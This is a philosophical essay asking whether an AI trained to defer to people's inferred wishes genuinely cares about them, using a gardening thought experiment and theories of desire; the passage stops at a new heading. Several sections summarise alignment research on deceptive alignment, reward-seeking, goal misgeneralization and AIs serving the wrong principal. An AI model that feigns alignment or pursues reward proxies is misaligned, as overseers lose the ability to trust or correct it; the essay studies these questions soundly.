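# Whether an AI trained to defer to people's inferred wishes thereby cares about what they want

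## The question: caring about what people want, and a habit that looks the same

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Much of it now concerns assistants built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the numbers inside it. In one stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the network produces many answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

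During training, high scores mostly go to answers that give people what they asked for, so the finished assistant mostly does what its users appear to want. It works out what someone wants from instructions, context and background knowledge, and its conclusion is an *inferred wish*. People disagree about whether an assistant that reliably acts on inferred wishes cares about what people want. It may care, or training may have given it only a very broad habit of complying. One proposed test is to change the assistant's beliefs about a person's wishes and see whether its behavior changes to match, but a broad habit of complying might produce the same change.

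### Two readings of "it wants what people want"

The claim that an AI wants what people want is ambiguous in a way that the philosopher W. V. Quine described in 1956. He considered the sentence "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a kind of sailing boat). *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Crawford, 2008) explains that the speaker may have a particular sloop in mind, or may only want what Quine called relief from slooplessness, in which case any sloop will do. Quine's other example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, is "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". Either Ralph suspects a particular person, or he merely believes, as most people do, that spies exist.

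Philosophers call the reading about a particular thing *de re* and the reading about whatever fits a description *de dicto*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three uses of these labels, two about sentences and one metaphysical, but writers on motivation mostly use a simpler version. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, takes it from Jamie Dreier, whose example is "Kalista desires to do what is right". On the de re reading, Kalista has many separate desires, one for each thing that is in fact right, while on the de dicto reading she has a single standing desire to do whatever is right. Dreier points out that she could have this standing desire with no idea of what the right thing is. Carbonell adds that she could also have it along with a wrong idea of what is right, and it would then lead her to do wrong.

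Caring about what people want has the same two readings as caring about what is right. *De dicto caring* is caring that people get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. *De re caring* is caring about the particular things people in fact want, such as roses, honesty or health, under those descriptions rather than as "what people want".

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano chose the de dicto reading in 2018, when he defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In his example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. The assistant is not trying to do what the operator wants de re, because it is trying to buy apples, but it is trying to do so de dicto, and Christiano counts it as aligned. Its mistake is a lack of knowledge, and correcting it would make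 the assistant better but not more aligned. Such an assistant also has a reason to find out more, and should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, and much of the imprecision comes from the word "trying". Nobody has settled how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. A system may not be trying to achieve what its training optimized for, just as hardly anyone tries to maximize reproductive fitness even though evolution optimized humans for it. Christiano thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to make precise. The researcher Wei Dai objected that operators can be wrong about their own values, so an AI could count as aligned while helping with something harmful. Christiano replied that "want" stood for some idealization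 of a person's wishes, which is hard to define.

The trouble with "trying" also arises in experiments. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test of whether language models work harder for outcomes they seem to prefer. The experimenters inferred each model's preferences from its choices between pairs of outcomes. They then gave the models tasks on which a preferred or less preferred outcome supposedly depended, and a panel judged the results. No model produced reliably better work on any task for the outcome it had seemed to prefer. If a person claimed to want something but made no extra effort for it, we would doubt the claim. It is less clear what to conclude about a language model, because it may not habitually save effort.

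### Mara's garden

Suppose an AI assistant tends a garden for a woman named Mara, who wanted roses throughout the assistant's training. Training could have produced any of three systems.

System A plants roses whenever it finds an empty flower bed, regardless of what Mara wants. System B infers what Mara wants and does it, whether the matter is flowers, watering or an order to the nursery. It has a *deferring disposition*, a trained tendency to do whatever the inferred wish calls for, across many subjects. System C also infers what Mara wants, but it then predicts what each available action would lead to and picks the one most likely to get her what she wants. Its planting is *outcome-directed action*, which an agent chooses because it expects the action to bring about a result it favors.

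Mara's garden is full of roses whichever system she has, so telling the systems apart requires looking at what they would do if they believed something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on whether a model's behavior would have been meaningfully different had its beliefs been different. Its experiments alter a model's beliefs about the program that scores its answers, but the idea applies equally to beliefs about Mara. A *belief-tracking test* changes a system's beliefs about what someone wants and measures whether its behavior changes to match. For example, the test could lead the assistant to believe that Mara now wants tulips, even if she hasn't changed her mind.

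| System | Believes Mara wants roses | Comes to believe Mara wants tulips | Belief-tracking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always plants roses | Plants roses | Plants roses | Fails |
| B: does whatever Mara seems to want | Plants roses | Plants tulips | Passes |
| C: plans so that Mara gets what she wants | Plants roses | Plants tulips | Passes |

A careful version of the test needs a control, because training the assistant on documents about Mara and tulips to change its beliefs might lead it to plant tulips merely by making them more salient. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the method, addresses this by training two copies of a model on opposite beliefs about two parties who want different things. In the garden, one copy would learn that Mara wants tulips and her neighbor wants roses, and the other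 would learn the reverse. Both copies would have read about both flowers, so if each plants what it believes Mara wants, salience is a poor explanation.

Even a well-controlled test detects only whether behavior tracks beliefs about wishes, and tracking is neither necessary for every kind of caring nor sufficient for the kind people hope for. An analogy from Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* helps show why. In it, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to find out what it requires and do that, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell. Hubinger uses them to represent three kinds of trained network that perform equally well in training. If each man were given a convincing forgery with new commandments, Luther and Pascal would obey it, but Jesus would carry on as before because he never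 depended on the book.

Jesus resembles a de re carer and fails a belief-tracking test. Likewise, an assistant that cared de re about Mara's health might go on keeping poison away from the vegetables even after it believed that she no longer minded. Pascal passes the test but cares about something else. Luther is the de dicto carer, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes how a network might come to resemble him. The network first learns a lot about the goal of its training as part of its general knowledge. Training then changes the network's own objective so that it "points to" that knowledge, instead of writing a copy of the goal directly into the objective.

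### Why B is puzzling

Few people would say that A cares about Mara. A plants roses because training rewarded it for doing so, and it would keep planting them even if she came to hate them. Psychologists call this a *habit*, meaning a response that a cue triggers because the response earned reward in the past, regardless of how much its outcome is valued now.

But training produced B's tendency in the same way, by rewarding B when it did what Mara seemed to want. If that history makes A's planting a mere habit, it seems to make B's planting one too. Yet B behaves like C, the system that seems to have the best claim to care.

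B's action is a learned function *f*(*w*) of the inferred wish *w*. C chooses the available act *a* that maximizes P(Mara gets *w* | *a*), the probability that she gets what she wants if the assistant does *a*. As long as the world stays as it was in training, so that tulip bulbs grow into tulips and the nursery delivers what it lists, C's calculation gives the same action for a given wish every time. C's behavior could therefore be written as a fixed list that pairs each wish with an action, and B may simply have learned that list. If so, an experimenter who varies only *w* will see the same actions from B and C, no matter how many wishes they test.

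### Wishes about acts and wishes about outcomes

"Whatever Mara seems to want" is also ambiguous in another way. Mara may have a *wish about the act*, such as wanting the assistant to plant tulips, or a *wish about the outcome*, such as wanting tulips in bloom when her sister visits in May. Usually one act satisfies both wishes. But if the bed is waterlogged, the bulbs will rot, so planting them there does what she asked and still leaves her without flowers. To get her the flowers, the assistant has to drain the bed first, use pots, or at least tell her about the problem.

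Real wishes have more than two layers. Christiano illustrates this with a machine that chooses a chess move for someone. That person can have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), winning the game, and what winning would bring. It is not clear where in this series a wish stops being about the act.

How much B differs from C depends on B's training. If B learned only to carry out the act that Mara seems to want, it will plant the bulbs in the wet bed, and its compliance will clearly differ from C's planning. But suppose its training also covered many wishes about outcomes, in gardens where the obvious act often failed. To keep earning reward, B would have needed some way to tell which acts work. A system that infers what Mara wants to happen and chooses acts that will make it happen is already much like C. So "a disposition to do whatever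 people seem to want" may describe quite different mechanisms, depending on what people wanted during training and how hard it was to provide.

### What hangs on the answer

The practical issue is how the assistant will behave in situations unlike its training. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked identical to seeking the coin until somebody moved the coin. If B's deference is closer to running right than to seeking the coin, its good behavior in the garden is little evidence of how it will act when complying with someone's wishes would not benefit them.

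Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the most alarming version of this worry, in which training gives AIs a messy mix of strange drives that happen to earn high reward. In more powerful systems, or on inputs far from the training data, those drives lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but is less worried than its best-known proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate capability.

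Even if B cares de dicto about giving people what they want, it could still serve the wrong people or the wrong wishes. Hubinger compares this to a duckling, which needs to follow its mother and does so by following the first thing it sees after hatching. This fails if the first thing it sees is a human. An assistant could similarly learn to serve whoever is typing, or to do whatever the head of the company says, and these might never have differed in training from serving Mara.

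There are four main answers to whether B cares. The first, from the philosophy of desire, is that wanting something is having a suitable set of dispositions, so a sufficiently general disposition to defer is caring. The second, suggested by the psychology of habit, is that a response reinforced by past reward remains a habit however many subjects it covers. The third, drawn from the debate about moral motivation, is that a system could reliably track what people want without either habit or de dicto caring, since it might acquire a new, direct concern for tulips whenever it comes to believe that Mara wants them. The fourth, from machine learning, is that the distinction between habit and outcome-directed action does not carry over to trained networks, because psychologists drew it for animals, by making a food less attractive and checking whether the animal kept working for it.

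## The view that a general enough disposition to defer is caring

The case for saying that B cares begins with the theory that a desire is a disposition, a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, much as fragility is a tendency to break when struck. Many philosophers hold this view, and even Timothy Schroeder, who argues against it, calls it the standard theory of desire. Robert Stalnaker gave a standard definition in *Inquiry* (1984): to desire that P, where P is some state of affairs, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this definition to AI systems.

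The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. Someone who walks to the kitchen for milk wants milk even if the fridge is empty, because the walk would have got them milk if they had been right about the fridge. Stalnaker similarly defines believing that P as being inclined to do what would get you what you desire if P and your other beliefs were true. Since desire and belief are each defined in terms of the other, a single act isn't enough to tell what someone desires. Someone who wanted juice and believed the fridge held juice would take the same walk.

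Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) distinguishes beliefs from desires by what happens to them when the world doesn't match. Suppose the assistant looks at a flower bed and sees no tulips. A belief that there were tulips in the bed should disappear, but a desire for tulips there should persist and dispose the assistant to go and get bulbs.

### Putting Mara's wishes into the definition

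Now let P be "Mara gets what she wants". B cares about this de dicto if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to give Mara what she wants, supposing B's beliefs are true. The argument that B meets this condition goes as follows:

1. B comes to believe that Mara wants *w*, and does *f*(*w*), the act that its training paired with that wish.
2. In a world where B's beliefs are true, Mara does want *w*.
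3. In that world, doing *f*(*w*) tends to bring *w* about.
4. So in that world, B's act tends to give Mara what she wants.
5. The same holds for the other wishes B might infer, whether they concern tulips, watering or the nursery.

On this view, System A doesn't care about what Mara wants, because it plants roses even when it believes that she wants tulips. The range of wishes B would defer to also explains why its desire would be de dicto. B can't simply want Mara to have tulips, because it would plant roses if it thought she preferred them. Whatever B believes about her wishes, its acts promote her getting what she wants.

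The weak point is the claim that doing *f*(*w*) tends to bring *w* about. If Mara just wants the tulips planted, the claim is trivially true, since planting them is what she wants. If she wants tulips in bloom by May, whether the claim is true depends on what B believes about gardening and whether those beliefs affect what it does. If B doesn't know that bulbs rot in wet soil, it can plant them in the waterlogged bed and still want Mara to have her flowers, just as the person at the empty fridge still wanted milk. But if B believes the bulbs will rot and plants them there anyway, its act would leave her without flowers in a world where its beliefs are true. B then fails the definition, at least for wishes of this kind, even though the bulbs die in both cases.

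Even if B knowingly plants bulbs that will rot, it easily meets Stalnaker's definition of desire when P is "I do the thing Mara wants me to do". So even a pure complier has a de dicto desire on this theory, but the desire is about its own conduct rather than how things turn out for Mara. Christiano's definition of alignment, on which an AI tries to do what its operator wants it to do, doesn't clearly separate this desire from one about outcomes. Most people who hope that an assistant cares about what they want would be disappointed to learn that it cared only about carrying out the acts they named.

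Smith's test raises a second difficulty for a simple version of B. Suppose the nursery sends daffodils by mistake. If B desires that Mara have tulips, that desire should persist when B sees the wrong bulbs and lead B to send them back. If training gave B only a one-time response to each request, B will do nothing after placing the order. But training might also have rewarded B for correcting bad deliveries, and then B would send the bulbs back. Each such addition brings B closer to fully meeting the definition, and those who say that B cares think caring involves nothing more than meeting it.

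All this assumes that a language model has states that deserve to be called beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for such states in Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They asked factual questions alongside false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how easily they could decode each candidate answer from the model's internal activity while it reasoned. The candidate that was easiest to decode predicted the final answer. Amplifying one candidate made it the final answer between 66.7% and 85.4% of the time. These "beliefs" are only representations of possible answers, whereas a belief that bulbs rot in wet soil would need connections to much else. Still, the experiment found internal states that change what a model does, which is what the definition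 requires.

### Does caring need a feeling?

Some theories of desire require more than behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call dispositional theories "narrow" if they leave out conscious experience and "wide" if they include it. On the hedonic theory, which is wide, to desire P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when P seems true. If B feels nothing, then on that theory B desires nothing and the argument above fails.

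Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow theories, partly because a person could apparently act from duty without taking pleasure in it. They also point out that if aliens arrived, we could plausibly tell that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This seems right about desire but less clearly right about caring, because in ordinary speech caring about someone involves being glad or worried on their behalf. But de dicto caring, in the sense that matters for alignment, is closer to desire. Mara wants to know whether the assistant will keep trying to get her what she wants, and a feeling would bear on that only if it affected what the assistant does.

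Representationalists instead hold that to desire P is to have an internal representation of P that plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss software agents, built around a language model, that easily meet this condition because they store their goals as English sentences. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents, asked them what they wanted to do there, and used their answers in its plans. B may store no such sentence. Its deference may be spread across the network's weights, and a representationalist would need to know whether anything in them represents Mara getting what she wants.

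### Desires that nobody chose

The natural complaint about B is that its deference came from training. B never considered whether to serve Mara, and the only reason it can give for serving her is that this is how it behaves.

But the same is true of anyone's deepest desires, as David Hume pointed out in 1751. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health, and if asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he has no reason to give. Philosophers call a desire that does not depend on any further desire a final desire. Nobody reasons their way to all of their final desires, because reasoning about what to do has to start from something one already wants. Biology and upbringing supply the starting points. Schroeder's account of how people normally form desires, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite, even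 gives a central place to the brain's reward system.

System C is in the same position. It plants tulips because it expects this to give Mara what she wants. The only explanation for why it favors that result is that training made it so. If a disposition is a mere habit whenever it is fixed, unchosen and not derived from anything else, then C has only a habit of pursuing Mara's satisfaction, the man who hates pain has only a habit of avoiding it, and nobody cares about anything.

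This argument answers the complaint, but it doesn't show that B's deference is a final desire. A knee reflex is also fixed, unchosen and underived, as is the urge in Warren Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees. So B's deference could have the same history as a final desire without being one. Hume's man has an aversion to pain that differs from a reflex because it combines with whatever he believes to guide what he does. He goes to the gym if he thinks exercise will help and to a doctor if he thinks a doctor will. To show that B's deference is a final desire, one would have to show that it combines with B's beliefs in a similar way.

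Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a way to draw this line when they discuss which desires contribute to a creature's wellbeing. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from being merely disposed to pursue it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an AI agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning toward its basic goals, but not when it acts from rote habit. A defender of B can accept this. Deference could be B's basic goal, which would need no reasoning behind it. B would still have to choose each planting by working out what will get Mara what she wants, and a B that had merely memorized its responses doesn't do that.

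### Ryle on habits and intelligence

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) offers another reason not to call B's deference a habit. Ryle thought that habits and intelligent abilities are both dispositions, but that a habit produces one kind of performance, each a copy of the ones before, while an intelligent ability shows itself in indefinitely many ways. His example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who watches for trouble, tries things out, and avoids repeating a mistake. He drew a similar contrast between drill, which teaches a soldier to slope arms the same way every time, and training, which develops the soldier's own judgment, as in learning to read a map.

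A's rose planting has one track, while B's deference has many, since Mara's wishes might lead it to plant tulips, cancel an order, or leave the garden alone for a week. If variety were enough to make a disposition intelligent, B's deference would clearly qualify.

Ryle's contrast between habit and intelligence depends on more than variety, however. A jukebox can play hundreds of songs, but it plays each one the same way every time. Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible remark. Ryle admired the mountaineer for adjusting as he goes. A trained network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so in one sense it has stopped learning, but it can still adjust within a single task, for example by choosing a drier bed for the rest of the bulbs after finding the first too wet. By Ryle's standard, a version of B acts intelligently if it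 adjusts like this when serving wishes it never met in training, and acts from habit if it only matches requests to stored acts.

Acting intelligently is not the same as caring, since a skilled pickpocket also adjusts as he goes. But Ryle also gave an account of motives. He argued that to say a man boasted out of vanity is to say that his boasting fits a general pattern, in which he does whatever he thinks will win people's admiration or envy whenever he sees a chance to win it. On this account, no separate inner push causes the boasting. If we replace admiration and envy with Mara's satisfaction, the pattern comes close to describing B. The phrase "thinks will win" is important, because a man who boasted at every party out of long practice, even when he could see that it made people despise him, would no longer fit the pattern.

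### Reading desires off behavior

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett tied desires more closely than Stalnaker did to what an observer can find out. On their view, interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behavior. In 1974, David Lewis posed the related problem of working out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) explains that Davidson limited the interpreter to facts about behavior, while Lewis also allowed facts about what goes on inside the system.

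Interpretationism seems to favor B in the garden example. Suppose an observer has watched B for a year. The observer could hypothesize that B wants roses in April, tulips in May, dry soil under the lavender and fewer orders from the nursery, or that B wants Mara to get what she wants. The second hypothesis is shorter, and together with B's beliefs about Mara, it predicts what B will do next month, when her wishes may have changed again.

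Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On their formulation, quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. An interpretation should have the best combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability, according to Berger and Dung's summary in *Mask or Mind?* (2026). Goldstein and Lederman think that states that meet this standard are real mental states and need no particular structure inside the machine. For Goldstein, desires exist if they belong to the best theory of behavior, just as tectonic plates exist if they belong to the best theory of geology. Whether a chatbot wants something is then an empirical question, and a given chatbot may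 not want its users to get what they want, because some other desire might predict its behavior better.

Philosophers who take this approach disagree about how much the evidence supports. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), find a good case that language models represent the world, but consider the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

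Smolin and Wilder's experiment is relevant here, although it concerns beliefs more than desires. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 different questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. It predicted much less for weaker models.

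Smolin and Wilder's findings about instructions are the most relevant to B. They described the same stakes to the models in three ways. They could say, for example, that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, which implies testing whenever the chance of disease exceeds 1/(2+1), or about 33%. They could also state the 33% threshold directly, or offer a bet at equivalent odds. Weaker models changed their behavior with the wording, and were often more reluctant to act when the choice was framed as a bet. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting on the instructed stakes whatever the wording. So a capable model can work out when to act from how much someone minds each kind of error, which is more than obeying an explicit command. But these were one-off hypothetical choices in which the models were told what mattered and nothing depended on the answer.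 Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the models really believe anything.

Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of what desire is that a system which desires X will do what it believes will bring X about, so an AI with desires should roughly obey that principle. He proposes a broader category of "generalized" attitudes, including goals, which a system could have without having a mind, and he does not conclude that current AI systems have desires in the ordinary sense. A later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls such states *quasi-desires*. A system quasi-desires something if its behavior makes sense on the interpretation that it desires that thing. Chalmers's reason for this caution, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), is that most philosophers don't think interpretable behavior is enough for belief. In this terminology,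 B plausibly quasi-desires that Mara get what she wants, but whether B desires this in the ordinary sense remains open.

Chalmers would also like to examine a system's internal states, using a "thought log" that lists its goals and judgments as they arise. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. For C in the garden, a log would show the goal that Mara have tulips in May, followed by judgments about which bed will produce them. For the simplest B, it might show only the judgment that Mara wants tulips and then the planting. The absence of a goal from B's log would be evidence against caring, but perhaps not decisive, since Chalmers holds that a network can have goals without being built around explicit representations of them. When he wrote, nobody could produce such a log. Existing methods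 for decoding a network's internal states worked mostly on beliefs and did not obviously extend to goals.

Congdon objects that an assistant's apparent desires are too unstable to count for much, because one prompt asking it to play a villain can reverse them. This would count against a claim that the assistant has a de re concern for honesty, but it is a weaker objection to de dicto caring. If Mara wants to hear a villain's speech, an assistant that supplies one is still giving her what she wants. The reversal would count against B only if the prompt led the assistant to act against wishes it still attributed to her.

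A related worry is that B merely plays a character who cares. Berger and Dung discuss one such view, on which the caring belongs to the character, as Hamlet's beliefs belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. They think this is inherently hard to test, because good roleplay looks so much like the real thing and it is often unclear what roleplay theories predict. An interpretationist could reply that if the character reliably governs what happens in the garden, the character is the agent to interpret. Goldstein and Lederman say something like this when they treat each conversation with a chatbot as a separate agent with its own desires.

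### The thermostat

If acting so as to bring about P is enough for desiring P, thermostats seem to desire warm rooms. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, and when its sensor is wrong, it does what would have worked if the sensor had been right. Some people take this as proof that the whole approach is mistaken.

Dennett answered that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device. He gave the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. The attribution is accurate, but we learn nothing new about the lectern from it. A thermostat is only a slightly better candidate. Anyone who knows that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch can predict all of the thermostat's behavior, and learns nothing more by hearing that it wants the room to be warm.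 Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has a goal in the generalized sense, and his example of a simple quasi-desire is a robot vacuum cleaner that "desires" to cover the floor of an apartment. This avoids the absurdity, but we learn rather little about B from hearing that it has a goal in this sense.

B meets Dennett's standard far better than a thermostat does. Nobody can predict how B will respond to Mara's next request by tracing billions of numbers through the network. The obvious alternative is to assume that B will do whatever it believes she wants, which already credits B with beliefs about her mind. A skeptic who accepts these beliefs but denies that B has a desire must still explain why B plants tulips when it believes Mara wants them, since a spiteful gardener with the same belief would plant nettles. On a dispositional theory, whatever makes B act differently from that gardener is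 a desire of some kind.

B could still have a desire to comply rather than a desire that Mara get what she wants, and the two desires would lead to the same behavior until a case like the wet bed came up. If they led to the same behavior in every possible case, Dennett would say that there was no further fact about which desire B had. Lewis could disagree, because he let the interpreter use the physical facts about Karl as well as Karl's behavior.

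## The view that it remains a habit, however general

If a system's internal workings matter, as Lewis allowed, B could behave exactly like someone who cares about Mara's wishes and still not care about them. An automatic telephone exchange connects a caller to whichever of several million numbers she dials, and nobody thinks the exchange cares whom she talks to. The callers supply the variety in what it does, and B may likewise do so many different things only because Mara wants so many different things. Training could have given B a rule as simple as the exchange's, which is to detect what someone wants and then do it. On this view B, like A, has a habit, but one triggered by other people's wishes rather than by an empty flower bed.

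The obvious difficulty is that B's deference, like a desire, depends on what B believes. So the skeptic would benefit from an example of a disposition that works together with someone's beliefs but doesn't seem to be a desire.

### The man who turns on radios

Quinn's radio example comes from "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), where he imagines being the man with the urge. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he isn't turning on the radio as a means to something else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that the man isn't acting on reflex. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. He therefore seems to meet Stalnaker's definition of desire.

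Quinn thought that this state might help cause the man's behavior but gave him no reason for it, and he wasn't sure whether to call it a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it isn't one. They think that a desire that doesn't rest on anything further always gives a person some reason to act, and that this man has no reason to turn on radios because he doesn't feel drawn to the prospect of a radio playing or bothered by the prospect of a silent one. If B responds to Mara's unmet wishes as this man responds to silent radios, it has no more stake in whether her wishes are met than he has in whether radios play.

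Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, reply that the example leaves out too much. If the man's arm simply shoots out whenever he passes a radio, he doesn't want to turn it on, any more than people want to blink. But someone who wants to do something normally thinks about it, plans how to do it, and objects when others get in the way. If the man does all this, Copp and Sobel think we can say that he wants to turn on radios. He might deny it, but he may mean only that he doesn't endorse the desire, as ex-smokers often do when they say they have no desire for a cigarette.

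Quinn believed that turning on radios could be rational for the man only if he thought it was good in some way. Copp and Sobel doubt that adding such a thought would turn the urge into a desire. If the man can't rest because he keeps thinking how nice it would be if every radio were on, he sounds more obsessed than before, and he might still have no wish to turn one on. This matters for language models, which can fluently explain why people's wishes are important. If B merely complied, training it to give such explanations might only add a second habit.

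Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, suggests that the example seems strange because the man acts for no further end. But people do this too, as when they follow a bird's flight for its own sake, and we readily say that they want to. Pineda-Oliva then changes the example to a man who is disposed to be in noisy places. In a quiet room he turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, or starts to sing. It now seems natural to say that he wants noise.

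We know no more about this man's feelings than about the radio man's but, unlike the radio man, he has several ways to reach one outcome and uses whichever is available. A version of B that plants bulbs in a waterlogged bed because Mara asked for tulips resembles the radio man, while a version that drains the bed or finds pots resembles the man who wants noise. Quinn's example is therefore a good objection to saying that the first version cares, but a weak objection to saying that the second does.

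### A table of kind answers

Flexibility might not be enough either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a lookup machine that could respond sensibly to anything with nothing going on inside it that deserves to be called thought. Its programmers start with the finitely many sequences of sentences that someone could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To decide what counts as sensible, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

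When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types its fourth. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block thinks the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though it converses as well as Aunt Bertha.

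Block concluded that no pattern of behavior, however complete, is enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces the behavior. The same seems true of caring. Suppose Aunt Bertha is fond of Mara, and the programmers record in a table what Aunt Bertha would do about every wish in every possible state of the garden. A robot that followed this table would drain the wet bed and send back the wrong bulbs. It would pass any behavioral test that C could pass, even though Aunt Bertha is fond of Mara and the robot is not.

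A defender of the dispositional theory could answer that the robot has no beliefs, and so can't have desires that work through beliefs. But a defender who also defines beliefs by dispositions can't say this, because the robot has the right dispositions for both beliefs and desires. They must either accept that the robot cares or add a requirement about what goes on inside it.

Adding a requirement need not rule out B. Block excludes only certain kinds of processing, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He also thinks a machine would have its own intelligence if its designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents did much to produce it. So B would be an echo of its trainers only if it were replaying answers someone else had worked out, not merely because training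 produced its deference.

The table would also be too large to build. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. A conversation of 100 of them could then go in 10^1500 ways, more than there are particles in the universe. Block needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, but B is a real network. Fifty yes-or-no facts about the garden allow more than a thousand trillion situations for every wish, far too many for B to have stored an answer to each. If B keeps doing well in situations that weren't in its training, it must be using something more compact than a table. That could be a way of working out what will get Mara what she wants, or a few hundred rules of thumb.

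### The rat and the poison

The philosopher Gareth Evans drew a distinction in 1981 that helps separate these possibilities. His example, which Wright (1986) discusses, is a rat that has acquired a disposition to avoid a poisonous food. Evans denied that the rat believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only makes it avoid the food. A person with that belief could also keep the food away from her children, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up a resistance. Her choice would depend on her goals and her other beliefs, such as whether cooking destroys the poison.

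Evans's question about belief also applies to B's deference. Does a single state, working together with the rest of what B believes, produce everything B does for Mara, or did training install separate dispositions for flowers, watering, and dealing with the nursery? Separate dispositions could give the same results as a single state on every subject that training covered.

Another of Evans's examples suggests how to tell a bundle from a single state. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned the hundred sentences separately, while another learned the twenty words. Both understand the same sentences, but they would gain and lose sentences differently. If the second speaker learns an eleventh name from one sentence, she can understand nine more, and if she forgets a name, she loses all ten sentences that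 contain it.

The equivalent for B would be to teach it something new about Mara on one subject and look for effects on others. Suppose B learns, while discussing roses, that Mara says "I suppose so" when she means no. If a single state produces its deference, B should also interpret "I suppose so" as a no when she says it about an order from the nursery. An experimenter could also train B to ignore her wishes about watering and see whether it becomes less deferential about flowers. Such an effect would be suggestive but not conclusive, because retraining a network on one subject can disturb its behavior on others for unrelated reasons.

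A single state behind the behavior isn't enough, since the telephone exchange has a single mechanism too. Evans's other condition requires the state to work together with many beliefs. If Mara wants tulips for her sister's visit, B should act differently on learning that the visit has moved to June, that the nursery has run out of bulbs, or that the neighbor has some to spare. Mara's wish is the same in all these cases, so a rule that chose an act from the wish alone would produce the same act each time, however many wishes it covered.

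Defenders of the dispositional theory can accept most of this. Schroeder objected that habits also dispose people to act but aren't desires. Pineda-Oliva replies with a contrast much like Ryle's, between a childhood habit of pacing whenever the phone rang and a desire to visit Canada, which can lead to many different actions. If that is the difference, both sides would say the simplest B acts from habit, and both would have to look at how a more capable B works before deciding whether it does too.

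### Desire as a matter of reward

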